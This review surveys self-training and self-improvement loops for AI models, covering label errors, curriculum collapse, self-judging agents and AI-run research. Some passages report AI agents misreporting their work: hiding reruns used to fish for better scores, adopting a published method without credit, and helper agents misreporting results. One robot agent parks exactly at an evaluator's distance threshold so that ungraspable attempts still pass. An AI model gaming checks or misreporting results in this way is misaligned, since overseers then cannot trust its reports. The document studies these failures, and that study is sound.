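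That experiment also had to use separate copies of the model for forecasting and answering, because training a copy to forecast left it unable to answer questions. If a training loop updated only the answering copy, the forecasting copy would keep forecasting the success of the old version.

*Continual Calibration* (2026) recommends keeping a small set of labelled examples for each task and using them to reset confidence thresholds after every update. Like any recalibration, this would not improve discrimination, and it needs fresh outcomes from the updated model. A loop that already runs hidden tests can collect these outcomes with little extra work, but one that relies on the model's own judgment has no outcomes for correcting that judgment.

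## Training loops in which a model picks and grades its own practice

In some training loops, a model writes its own practice problems, decides which answers are right, and trains on them, with no outside results to correct it. Developers build such loops because people are slow and expensive at writing problems with reliable answers, and may eventually struggle to write ones hard enough to teach a strong model anything. The loops rely on the model's self-assessment to choose problems of suitable difficulty and to grade the answers.

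### How R-Zero sets its own curriculum

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, describe a loop for maths that starts without any problems or answers. It uses two copies of one base model: a Challenger that writes problems and a Solver that answers them. A round has five steps:

1. The Challenger writes problems, and the Solver answers each one ten times.
2. The most common answer becomes the label, which the loop treats as correct. The share of the ten answers that match the label, a, stands in for the Solver's success rate.
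3. Reinforcement learning rewards the Challenger with 1 − 2|a − ½|, minus a penalty if the problem's wording resembles that of many others in the batch.
4. The updated Challenger writes 8,000 new problems. The Solver answers each one ten times, and the loop keeps the problems where three to seven answers match the label.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the Solver on these problems, with a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 for any other.

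The next round starts from the updated Challenger and Solver. Before the penalty, the Challenger's reward is 1 when five of the Solver's ten answers match, 0.4 when eight match, and 0 when all ten match. R-Zero favours problems of medium difficulty because the Solver learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt earns the same reward.

Like most loops of this kind, R-Zero measures difficulty by how consistent the Solver's answers are, not by the Solver's own estimate of its chance of success. The overconfidence that models show in such estimates therefore doesn't directly affect the measurement. Measuring consistency takes a lot of computation, since step 4 alone requires 80,000 answers per round. Having the Solver forecast its success on each problem would take far less, but its overconfidence would then affect which problems are chosen for practice.

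### Eight matching answers, all wrong

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 24, and the Solver answers 12 in eight of ten attempts and 24 in the other two. The loop then labels 12 as correct and estimates the Solver's success rate at 80%, when it is really 20%.

Training the Solver on these ten answers would make the wrong answer, 12, more likely and push strongly against the right answer, 24. R-Zero's training method takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average reward for that problem and divides by the standard deviation. Here the average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each 12 gets (1 − 0.8) / 0.4 = 0.5 and each 24 gets (0 − 0.8) / 0.4 = −2.

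R-Zero would drop this problem, because eight matching answers fall outside its range of three to seven. But a Solver that answers 12 on 80% of its tries will give that answer seven times or fewer in about a third of batches of ten, and the problem will then enter training with the wrong label. If training raises the share to 95%, this will happen only about 1% of the time, and the loop will nearly always skip the problem as too easy. A forecast that tracks consistency would also rate it as too easy.

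Errors in the label can only make the Solver look better than it is. When the label is right, a equals the share of right answers. When the label is wrong, a is usually higher than that share and never lower, because the right answer cannot be more common than the most common answer.

A faulty problem can also look like good practice. If a problem has two readings and the Solver picks each half the time, the Challenger earns the full reward, although the Solver can learn little from it. R-Zero's lower limit of three matches removes only problems where the answers are widely scattered.

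A training loop that uses coding tasks can avoid majority-vote labels. In *Absolute Zero*, one model proposes and solves coding tasks, and a program runs the code to check the answers. This check would reject a wrong answer no matter how often the model repeated it.

### Labels that got worse as problems got harder

Huang and colleagues had stronger models check R-Zero's labels, first GPT-4o and later Gemini. The table shows the results beside the average score of a Solver with 4 billion parameters on seven maths tests:

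| Round | Labels correct, GPT-4o check | Labels correct, Gemini check | Average maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 42.6 |
| 1 | 79% | 71% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 56% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 49% | 49.1 |
| 4 | | 42% | 46.5 |

GPT-4o and Gemini make mistakes, so the exact figures are uncertain, but both checks showed a steady fall. Harder problems explain at least part of the fall. The Solver from the first round answered 59% of the first-round problems correctly but only 47% of the third-round ones.

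The Solver's test scores kept rising until about half its labels were wrong. They could rise despite the errors because each label was a majority vote, which is usually more accurate than a single answer. On the third-round problems, 63% of the labels were right by GPT-4o's check, compared with 47% of the first-round Solver's single answers. If that Solver learned to give the majority answer every time, its accuracy on those problems would rise to 63% without any new knowledge.

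Results in *TTCS* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) fit this explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model, got 7.1% of single answers right on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and its majority answer was right on four problems (13.3%). An earlier method, which trains a model on its own majority answers, raised the model's single-answer accuracy to 13.2%, even though nearly nine in ten of those majority answers would have been wrong at the start. The model's answers probably also became much more alike. Anyone judging the model by its consistency would then expect it to solve almost every problem, when it failed most of them. The remedy in *TTCS* is to generate variants of each hard problem that are closer to the model's current ability, where the majority answer is more often right.

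Some of R-Zero's gains did not depend on a well-chosen curriculum. On a test of school maths, the Solver rose from 72.6% to 92.1% over three rounds, but training it on problems from an untrained Challenger raised it to 87.9%. Across all seven tests, the untrained Challenger accounted for 1.8 of the 6.5 points gained.

Using one model for both roles made the labels less accurate. By the third round, 33% were right, compared with 49% with two models, and the test score peaked after the first round. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model that writes and solves its own problems becomes overconfident because of its internal biases. The single model may also have written harder or less clear problems, which would make the labels less accurate even if it were no more overconfident.

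### Keeping wrong labels out of training

*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyRL, a method that takes 20,000 problems from an existing maths collection instead of generating them. Of these, 2,000 are easy and have answers; the other 18,000 are harder and have none. The model first trains on the easy problems, then answers each harder problem twice. If the two answers match, the problem enters training with that answer as its label. If they differ, the model reviews its answers, and the method accepts the result only if the uncertainty is low enough. The remaining problems wait for the next round, when the improved model tries them again. Label accuracy rose over three rounds.

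A 7-billion-parameter model's average score on five maths tests rose from 38.5 to 45.3 after the first round, 46.6 after the second and 50.6 after the third. Training on only the 2,000 easy problems raised it to 43.3, and training on all 20,000 problems with their answers raised it to 49.5.

EasyRL's rising label accuracy is consistent with R-Zero's falling accuracy, because EasyRL measured accuracy on the same 18,000 problems each time, while R-Zero's problems became harder. R-Zero's Solver also improved on the first-round problems, with an accuracy of 48% before training and 59%, 57% and 61% after the first, second and third rounds.

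Still, EasyRL's problems come from an existing collection, so they are less likely to be faulty than R-Zero's, and some have known answers. EasyRL also starts with problems on which the model's answers agree, where labels are more often right, whereas R-Zero looks for disagreement. Both the known answers and the selection seem to matter. In a test that also included science questions, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 47.2 with the full method, 43.7 without the initial training on easy problems, and 43.3 without the selection of labels.

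The selection would not catch the Solver that wrongly answers 12 on 80% of its tries and correctly answers 24 on the rest. Two of its answers would both be 12 in 64% of cases and both be 24 in 4%, so when they matched, the label would be wrong 94% of the time. Repeated mistakes of this kind may limit how long the method keeps working. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* that rounds after the third brought little gain or made the model worse, and suggest that label errors had built up.

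*JURY-RL* (2026) proposes an answer by majority vote and accepts it only if a proof check confirms it. When the check is inconclusive, the method penalises the majority answer and rewards promising alternatives. The penalty grows with the size of the majority, so it would be larger for eight matching answers than for four. This would help the Solver stop answering 12, but it would also penalise a right answer that the check failed to confirm.

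### Problems that become too alike

Even with accurate labels, a Challenger could keep writing the same kind of problem. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a measure of variety in the wording of R-Zero's problems fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 training steps. The measure later recovered, but mainly because the problems became much longer, and a longer text contains more distinct word pairs. The added length also made the problems harder without requiring deeper reasoning.

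Accurate self-assessment would not by itself prevent this loss of variety. Even if the loop used the Solver's exact success rate on every problem, the difficulty reward would be the same for a hundred versions of one problem it solves half the time as for a hundred different problems it solves half the time. R-Zero's only defence is the penalty for similar wording. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, points out that this penalty misses problems with the same content in different words and does not carry over from one batch to the next.

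Mishra's remedy, Prism, sorts about 12,500 existing competition problems into 128 groups by meaning. It then keeps a running count of how many problems the Challenger has written in each group, and multiplies the difficulty reward by

1 + 5e^(−n/m),

where n is the count for the problem's group and m is the average count. The multiplier is 6 for a group the Challenger has never used, 2.8 for one it has used an average amount, and 1.2 for one it has used three times as much.

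Prism scored higher than five other self-training methods on six of seven maths tests and beat R-Zero by about four points on two of them. Greater variety may not explain the whole gain, because Prism also builds each new Challenger from the latest Solver.

Prism does not address wrong labels and may encourage some of them. Its difficulty reward peaks when 75% of the answers match, so a problem on which eight of ten answers give the same wrong result would receive 88% of the maximum reward. Its variety bonus also steers the Challenger toward neglected topics, where the Solver's majority answers may be less reliable.

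R-Few, the method of Yu, Liang and colleagues, uses a small amount of human data instead. The Challenger sees up to five human examples before it writes a problem, and the Solver trains on both human and generated problems. The variety and length of the problems stayed stable. The table compares R-Few with other methods, using average scores on nine tests of maths and general reasoning for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters:

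| Method | Source of problems | Source of answers | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | Model | Majority vote | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| Absolute Zero | Model | Running code | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| SPICE | Model, using documents | The documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few, about 2,300 human examples | Model and people | Majority vote and people | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, about 11,600 human examples | Model and people | Majority vote and people | 50.7 | 56.7 |
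| General-Reasoner, 232,000 examples | Existing dataset | Existing dataset | 54.3 | 56.0 |

Absolute Zero has the most reliable check on its answers but scored below R-Zero at both sizes, perhaps because it practises only on code and none of these tests involve programming. SPICE and R-Few, which both use outside text, did better than R-Zero. But they change both the problems and the answers, so the scores do not show whether more varied problems or better labels helped more. The scores for Absolute Zero and SPICE also come from a different study.

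Choosing problems of medium difficulty helps. Without this filter, the larger R-Few model's average maths score fell from 71.0 to 69.1. But difficulty is only a rough guide to what a model can learn from a problem. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which studies agents that learn to use tools, criticises R-Zero's reward for this reason. The reward depends on how much the Solver's answers disagree, but they can disagree even when a problem doesn't require a tool.

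### Collapse with an external grader

A model's performance can also collapse when an external check grades its answers. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on programming problems, rewarding it only according to whether an automatic grader passed its code. In one 200-step run, the share of programs that passed rose from 25% to 81% within the first 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero. The model did not choose the problems or grade its answers, so its self-assessment cannot have caused the collapse. Lin attributes it to training that first strengthened useful habits, then narrowed the model to fragile patterns that happened to earn rewards.

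The 200-step result is from a single run, but Lin found similar rises and falls in shorter runs with several random seeds. After ten consecutive 20-step stages, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass rate averaged 11.8% across five runs. Basing each stage's length on when the previous stage had peaked, and carrying the best version forward, raised this to 22.2% across three runs. A different training algorithm reached 20.7%, but the model still lost about 17 points between the peak and the end of each stage.

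Stopping at the peak requires measuring the pass rate during training. A loop that relied on majority votes could fail to detect the decline, because a model that settles on a few fragile patterns may give more consistent answers as it gets worse.

R-Zero's decline probably has several causes. A Solver with 0.6 billion parameters started to get worse after the first round, when 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter Solver kept improving until its label accuracy had fallen to 49%. So no single level of label accuracy triggers the decline. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on a model's own output also reduces variety and amplifies the model's biases.

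Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*. Accuracy on 500 held-out maths problems peaked at 43.0% in the fourth round and ended at 28.9%. The share of problems the model solved at least once in eight tries also fell, from 75.4% to 55.6%, so it had lost the ability to solve some problems and become less reliable on others. The average number of different correct solutions per problem fell by almost half.

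Wang and colleagues ran six methods for 15 rounds, and all six improved, levelled off and then declined. The comparison methods included Absolute Zero, which checks answers by running code. This suggests that such checks do not prevent an eventual decline.

Their remedy is to stop training when a round adds little that is new. They train a small language model on the problems and solutions from one round, then measure how much worse it predicts the next round's text. They stop when this difference stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row. Across the six methods, this raised the average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, less than one point below what stopping at the best round would have achieved. The rule doesn't require correct answers or the model's assessment of its own work. It can detect when practice has become repetitive, but it would still count a round full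 of new mistakes as new material.

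## Agent loops that judge their own changes

Some improvement loops edit a website, a robot's software or an agent's instructions rather than the model itself. In the simplest of these, the agent that made an edit also decides whether to keep it.

### One agent and three judges

In the July 2026 pilot *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi kept the agent, its tools and its task the same and changed only the judge. The agent edited a small website to get more visitors to sign up. A simulation stood in for the visitors and calculated sign-ups from four features of the site: whether it had a clear sign-up button, the size of the page, the number of steps to sign up, and the length of the text. The agent had no access to the simulation.

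Each of the three judges controlled three runs of six changes, and the loop undid every change that its judge rejected:

- Self-judgment accepted any change that the agent had made and justified.
- A more capable model read the complete files, the latest edit and its own past verdicts. Its prompt told it to reject by default and warned that decorative additions can cost sign-ups.
- The external check accepted a change only if simulated sign-ups rose.

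The site started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups. In the table, a bad change is one that did not raise them:

| Judge | Bad changes accepted | Good changes accepted | Best result | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 100% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| More capable model | 40% | 63% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured sign-ups | 0% | 100% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

With every judge, 56% of the proposed changes were bad. When the agent judged its own changes, it accepted all of the bad ones and ended 19% below the best result it had reached.

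The judge in the last row has a perfect record by definition, because it used the same measurement that defines a good change. The more capable model's record is more informative. It accepted nine changes, four of which (44%) lowered sign-ups, and rejected three of the eight good changes (38%). Its approval multiplied the odds that a change was good by about 1.6, close to the figure for the lenient judge in the earlier arithmetic. Even that may overstate its skill, because nine changes picked at random from the 18 would include at least five good ones about a third of the time.

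The judge's mistakes were reasonable. It accepted a restyled banner with a list of benefits, which reduced sign-ups by 23, and rejected two rewrites that would have gained 15 and 16 sign-ups because it thought the rewrites had broken some links. It could work out how large a page was, but it couldn't tell from what it read how much page size mattered to these visitors.

On a second task, the files themselves showed whether a change had succeeded. The page had to meet five requirements, such as having an email field, exactly three sign-up steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The same model made no mistakes here, but self-judgment still accepted every change, half of which were useless.

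Measuring sign-ups could have helped by blocking bad changes or by giving the agent better information. To tell which, Park and Choi ran a version in which the agent learned only whether the loop had accepted its change, not the sign-up numbers. The final result averaged 110.0, close to the 113.0 with the numbers, so most of the benefit probably came from blocking bad changes.

### From 33 sign-ups to 104, then down to 91

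One of the self-judged runs went as follows:

| Change | Sign-ups afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting site | 33 |
| Removed two sign-up steps | 47 |
| Wrote a new headline and added a clear button | 95 |
| Removed a verification step | 104 |
| Added praise from users above the button | 98 |
| Put an email field on the landing page | 97 |
| Added a named testimonial | 91 |

The agent judged its changes correctly while the site had obvious faults, but incorrectly once it had fixed them. Sign-ups still nearly tripled by the end. However, the loop had no way to detect that it should have stopped after the third change.

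That third change also shows a weakness in the measurement. Removing verification raises sign-ups partly by letting in people who give false addresses. In another run, the more capable model rejected a similar proposal from the agent for this reason, and the pilot counted the rejection as an error.

The pilot is small, with one agent, one open-ended task and three runs per judge. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) found that the results of such agents vary between runs and with the order of tasks, so the exact percentages may not replicate. The percentages also depend on the simulation's formula, which penalised testimonials for the space they took up but gave them no way to attract visitors. Park and Choi reply that most changes experts find plausible also fail in real website experiments, about two-thirds by some reports. Park and Choi also changed their definition of an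 error after drafting their plan. The draft counted only accepted changes with exactly zero effect, which would have put every judge's error rate at zero. The new definition is more sensible because it also counts harmful changes.

The evidence about self-assessment is also limited, because the agent never had to review a finished change or estimate the probability that it had worked. If asked, it might have given lower probabilities to its bad changes than to its good ones, as many models do.

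Park and Choi ran the pilot because of a similar failure in a real web service. Over six weeks, an agent loop there accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while sign-ups, payments and visits stayed flat or at zero. The loop detected the stagnation, but it counted new analysis as progress, including analysis of the stagnation itself. After an external check started to require real results, the agent switched from writing analyses to releasing changes. This is a single case without a comparison, so something else may have caused the switch.

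### Choosing what to work on

An agent loop has to identify what needs changing before it can evaluate a change. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, call this stage diagnosis and review several ways it can misdirect effort. If generated examples replace real ones, rare cases disappear from the examples, and the system no longer detects its failures on them. A model's reviews of code can become more favourable while the code gets worse. A system may also detect a failure but attribute it to the wrong step. The paper recommends keeping real examples alongside generated ones, and testing a suspected cause by changing it while holding everything else fixed.

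*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to comparing noticed weaknesses with actual ones. Agents wrote programs that could do a task without calling a model at every step, along with checks meant to call the agent back if something went wrong. The programs scored high, but when the researchers changed the environment, the checks missed at least half of the resulting failures in four of five types of task.

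The agents could usually repair these failures once something called them back, so their main difficulty was noticing them. A monitor built from records of normal runs caught most of the failures in three of the five types, which shows that evidence of those failures was available. After learning that nothing else would call it back, the strongest agent wrote much better checks, which caught most failures. It could therefore anticipate its own failures better than its earlier checks had suggested.

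Agents can improve by working on known failures. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), a loop that trained Qwen3.8-27B on tasks it had failed raised the model's score on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, from 59.4% to 75.8%. The gain came from 27 tasks the model had initially failed, so it measures how much repairing failures helps, not whether the model can find them. *RSIGym* (2026) compared agents on how well they improved AI systems. Claude agents spent more time than the others diagnosing failures and revising the software around the model, and they had the two highest scores. But their five research sessions took 24 to 37 hours in total, compared with 9 to 12 for GPT agents, and the extra time may have helped in other ways.

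None of these experiments compared a loop that works on the weaknesses a model lists with one that works on those measured by tests. That comparison would show how much effort a loop wastes when the model misidentifies its weaknesses.

### 123 rounds in a simulated kitchen

Measured weaknesses can also be a poor guide. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Wang (2026) had coding agents improve a simulated robot's software for 123 rounds. The main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, which takes about 15 steps. The agents, first GPT-5.6 Sol and later GPT-6 Astra, studied recorded failures, wrote code and installed new vision models. Every change to the robot's skills had to pass tests in the simulation. People could repair the tests, the loop's memory and its description of the robot, but not the robot's skills.

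The loop accepted 57 changes, but the robot failed the fridge task in all 486 completed attempts. It put an object in a sink in 14 of 230 attempts, but in nine of those successes the program had failed at some step. In some of these, the robot dropped the object and it happened to land in the sink.

Many of the accepted changes did fix something, but a better skill helps only if the robot gets far enough to use it. Suppose a change raises the chance of a good grasp from 20% to 60%. If the robot reaches the grasping step in 5% of attempts, and completes the remaining steps after 10% of good grasps, the change raises the success rate by

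0.05 × 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.002,

or 0.2 percentage points. In round 118, the loop accepted a better grasping skill that had beaten the old one in repeated tests on new scenes. The robot then failed all of its next 60 attempts.

This also distorted the record of failures. In the second half of the project, 57% of fridge attempts failed at the first step, so the loop collected a lot of evidence about finding things and very little about grasping or placing them. Of the 57 accepted changes, 51 concerned perception. A loop that works on its most frequent measured failures can therefore neglect weaknesses in later steps that it rarely reaches.

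The agents diagnosed problems well when the feedback was accurate. In one case, the mustard and mayonnaise started out of view, but the agent first tried to choose better among similar-looking objects. After people corrected the evaluator to report that the target was outside every camera's view, the agent requested software for choosing new viewpoints, found a bug in it, and built a working search skill.

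The agent never solved the problem of identifying the top shelf. The robot's vision models could find shelves but not determine which one was on top, so the agent kept adding geometric rules until that skill had more than 3,000 lines of code. A small vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, identified the right shelf in all four recorded views that Wang tried. But a person had to suggest using one, and the loop then built models without ever connecting them to the robot. The agent was also a vision-language model and had seen pictures of the failures. It probably could have recognised the top shelf, but it did not conclude that the robot needed a vision-language model.

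### Refusals that pointed to real faults

People made 113 repairs to the system around the robot, about two for every accepted change. The agent had already reported several of the faults they fixed when explaining why it declined to change a skill. For example, it reported 34 times that the description of the robot's movements was incomplete. The description had left out the torso lift, which the robot needed to reach the top shelf.

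However, the wording of the prompt strongly affected how often the agent refused. After people added a paragraph warning that the loop rejects narrow repairs, the agent made no edits in eight attempts over two rounds, but it made edits in 11 of 12 attempts once they rewrote the paragraph. The agent also declined one problem 15 times because its records showed a pending request for a new model, but the loop had lost that request. Wang gives examples of useful refusals but does not report what share of refusals were right, so it is unclear how much time an overseer would save by investigating them. The project was a single run without a comparison, and the agents and tests changed along the way.

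### Customer service with outside diagnosis

The 31-billion-parameter customer-service model in *CARE* handles food-delivery complaints alongside GPT-5.4 and learns from its own failures. A leading outside model inspects the most suspicious conversations. It also inspects some borderline ones and some that look fine, to find kinds of failure that its screening would otherwise miss.

For each confirmed failure, the outside model identifies whether the fault lies with the customer-service model, its instructions, a tool or the inspection itself. Only the customer-service model's faults become training material. The robot loop couldn't reliably identify the source of a failure, and often tried to fix grasping when the fault was in an earlier movement.

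A new version then has to pass several external checks. It handles 559 simulated cases, where a refund counts only if the model has actually issued it, whatever it tells the customer. The outside model inspects those conversations, and the combined score must be at least as high as the current version's. The new version then serves real customers alongside GPT-5.4, and a person decides whether to approve it. The results for the starting version and five updates were:

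| Version | Simulated cases passed | Conversations with a confirmed fault | Customer satisfaction, compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 93.0% | 6.4% | −4.6 points |
| Update 1 | 93.1% | 4.4% | −8.0 points |
| Update 2 | 94.6% | 4.7% | −4.9 points |
| Update 3 | 95.3% | 4.5% | −3.1 points |
| Update 4 | 95.2% | 4.1% | +0.3 points |
| Update 5 | 94.1% | 2.0% | +1.7 points |

GPT-5.4 passed 96.8% of the simulated cases and had a confirmed fault in 4.6% of conversations. The small model had roughly caught up with GPT-5.4 in satisfaction by the end, when the difference between them was not statistically significant.

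The first update improved both offline scores, but the gap in satisfaction widened. Few customers left ratings in the early periods, so the wider gap may be due to chance, but a loop that used only the offline scores would not have detected it. The project never tested having the customer-service model diagnose its own failures, so its results show that a loop with outside diagnosis can work, but not how much worse self-diagnosis would have been.

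### Are good external checks enough?

A loop with good external checks may not need accurate self-assessment. Park and Choi's pilot supports this view. The agent was wrong about more than half of its changes, yet the loop that measured sign-ups never regressed, and each mistaken belief wasted only one cycle. If tests are accurate and take few resources, a loop can work even if the agent believes every change it tries is an improvement.

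Real results are often slow and noisy, however. In the robot project, 16 of 36 differences between old and new skills failed to reappear when the loop ran the comparison again. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a site's sign-up rate from 10% to 10.5%, at the usual level of statistical significance, a company would need about 58,000 visitors for each version of the site. A forecast that ruled out even half of the bad ideas would save a lot of testing.

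A check can also measure the wrong thing. The robot's evaluator counted an object as reachable if it was within 0.85 metres of the base of the arm. In 276 recorded successes, the agent had parked the robot between 0.849 and 0.850 metres away, where the arm could not grasp the object. Pu and colleagues describe an agent that added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks because a benchmark contained faulty security certificates. Later versions of the agent inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code, even after more rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

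Ordinary software tests also miss many changes in behaviour. Pu and colleagues report that the existing tests for one simple coding agent rejected only 25% of edits that altered its behaviour. A set of tests chosen by an automated search rejected 60% of such edits, along with 4% of edits that left behaviour unchanged.

The inspection in *CARE* would also have been misleading on its own. When the researchers trained the model on the same repairs with a different method, it learned to hand customers over to human staff immediately. Because it made so few decisions, its rate of confirmed faults was 1.88%, slightly below the released version's 1.97%. But it passed only 15% of the simulated cases, so its combined score was far too low for release.

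External checks therefore need to be checked too, and a model's self-assessments could help with that even if they are too unreliable to approve changes. Wang suggests treating the agent's reasoned refusals as reports of possible faults in the tests. The loop would apply a proposed repair to its past decisions and check which verdicts changed. Wang has not yet tried this, and it would still require an independent way to decide whether the new verdicts were better.

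## How well AI agents judge their own research work

An AI system that improves itself would have to do AI research, where results come slowly and nobody knows the right answer beforehand. It would need to judge whether an idea had failed or had only been tested badly, and whether a gain was real or due to luck.

### Reruns missing from the write-ups

The research group Epoch AI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its past mistakes. Neither model had seen it before. Each had 3,000 hours on the chips used for training and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

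Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable's method brought no improvement. Both write-ups implied success. When their ideas didn't help, the agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which let chance raise their scores. If scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will average about 1.5 points above the method's true level, even if the method is useless.

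The agents' records show that both recognised this. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly, and only for some measures, while Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also described the agents' new mechanisms in detail, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier methods the agents drew on. Owen and Bye could not tell how far this was deliberate. The agents' working notes contained a more accurate assessment than their write-ups did.

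Newer models whose training data probably included SDPO still didn't match its performance. GPT-6 Astra did best, by adapting a partial version of SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several experiments went badly. It therefore misjudged a method known to work, presumably because its own implementation was faulty.

### Giving up on ideas too early

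In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and found that the agents dropped ideas quickly. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when tables of data no longer resemble the data a model was built to handle. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented chips for each paper. The human authors then graded the results as if reviewing for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

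The agents started with ambitious hypotheses, dropped them after small tests, and wrote papers about negative results rather than claiming a breakthrough. In the second project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no such detector could exist, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

A failed test is weak evidence against an idea if the test often misses real effects. Suppose 30% of ideas work, and a quick test detects a working idea 40% of the time and never approves a useless one. An idea that fails the test still has a 20% chance of working. If the test detects 90% of working ideas, that chance falls to 4%. The agents treated weak tests like strong ones, so they were too confident when they concluded that their ideas didn't work. The abandoned ideas may have been bad anyway, but they resembled the human authors' early approaches.

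The agents also received warnings that their papers were poor. A separate reviewing agent, which saw only the finished paper and a review form, never recommended acceptance. It usually returned a "Weak Reject", which was the right decision but too mild. It found many of the faults that the experts found, but listed the serious ones among minor ones. The agents writing the papers responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started again with a new approach. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection, and both left more than half of their model budget unspent. They may have had little choice but to submit something, since the instructions required a paper and did not let them report failure.

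These rejections don't prove that the reviewing agent could recognise good research. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Some AI reviewers are more lenient than others. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited it in their final reports despite harsher reviews from other tools. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), AI reviewers gave five agent-written papers favourable or borderline ratings for a workshop, but the researchers did not calibrate these ratings against human decisions.

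Human decisions are also an imperfect standard. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, so even an excellent forecaster would often be wrong about whether a particular committee will accept a paper. Anthropic estimates that researchers agree 77% of the time with the labels in TASTE, its benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research.

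Kirgis's team also tried something close to the diagnosis step of an improvement loop. They gave Claude Fable 5 the records of failed pilot runs and asked it to improve the software and instructions around the research agent. Fable gave too much weight to a single example and changed rules throughout, but did not seem to fix the main problems. The research agents had similarly drawn broad conclusions from small tests.

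### Different reports from the same model

Unlike Owen and Bye, Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught every case. The team repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had left its reruns out of its write-up for Epoch AI. This time, the model registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding.

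The agents' goals may explain the difference. Epoch AI's task gave the agents a score to beat, and reruns can raise it, whereas a research paper can report that an idea failed. But the studies also used different tools, instructions and questions, and neither varied only the goal.

Observing agents without such a comparison can show that a failure occurs and sometimes how it unfolds. If an agent leaves its reruns out of even one write-up, that shows overseers can't rely on write-ups alone, but not how often this happens or whether a different instruction would prevent it. Kirgis and colleagues base their findings on five runs, including two pilots, and acknowledge that they may have noticed failures they expected more readily than others.

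### Good at monitoring, poor at serving

Companies that use agents every day can collect many more results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents inside the company completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a trained model for its users.

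Knowing an agent's limits helps a user more when the agent's ability is more uneven. Suppose a team has 50 tasks of each of these two kinds, and a failure does as much harm as a success does good. If the team hands over all 100 tasks, it can expect 52 successes and 48 failures, a net gain of four. If it hands over only the monitoring tasks, the expected net gain is 29. But if the agent had a 52% chance of success on every task, the team would gain nothing by choosing among them.

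An agent that forecast a 79% chance of success for every monitoring task and 25% for every inference task would have an AUROC of 0.77 on this mix. That is better than any of the forecasts in Kaddour's coding experiment, but it relies only on the type of task, so a table of past success rates would do just as well. To be useful, the agent's forecasts would have to give more information than the table, such as which monitoring tasks it will fail.

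OpenAI's percentages measure how often agents succeed, not how well agents predict their own success. The percentages also cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. If researchers tend to keep the tasks they expect an agent to fail, the percentages partly reflect human judgment about the agent's limits, and could drop if agents chose their own tasks.

### Choosing good experiments

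Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) found in *TasteVal* that a model can choose experiments better than human experts. They tested 20 models on eight AI research problems, each with a numerical score to improve. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. They also recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and used the best expert attempt at each problem as the standard.

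Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard, meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The model's attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'.

A model can choose experiments well without knowing which will fail, as long as it tries promising ideas early and then gets a score that shows whether they worked. But to decide whether to abandon a whole approach, it has to estimate how likely it is that any of its remaining ideas will work. The agents in Kirgis's study made that decision badly, and they had no score to guide them.

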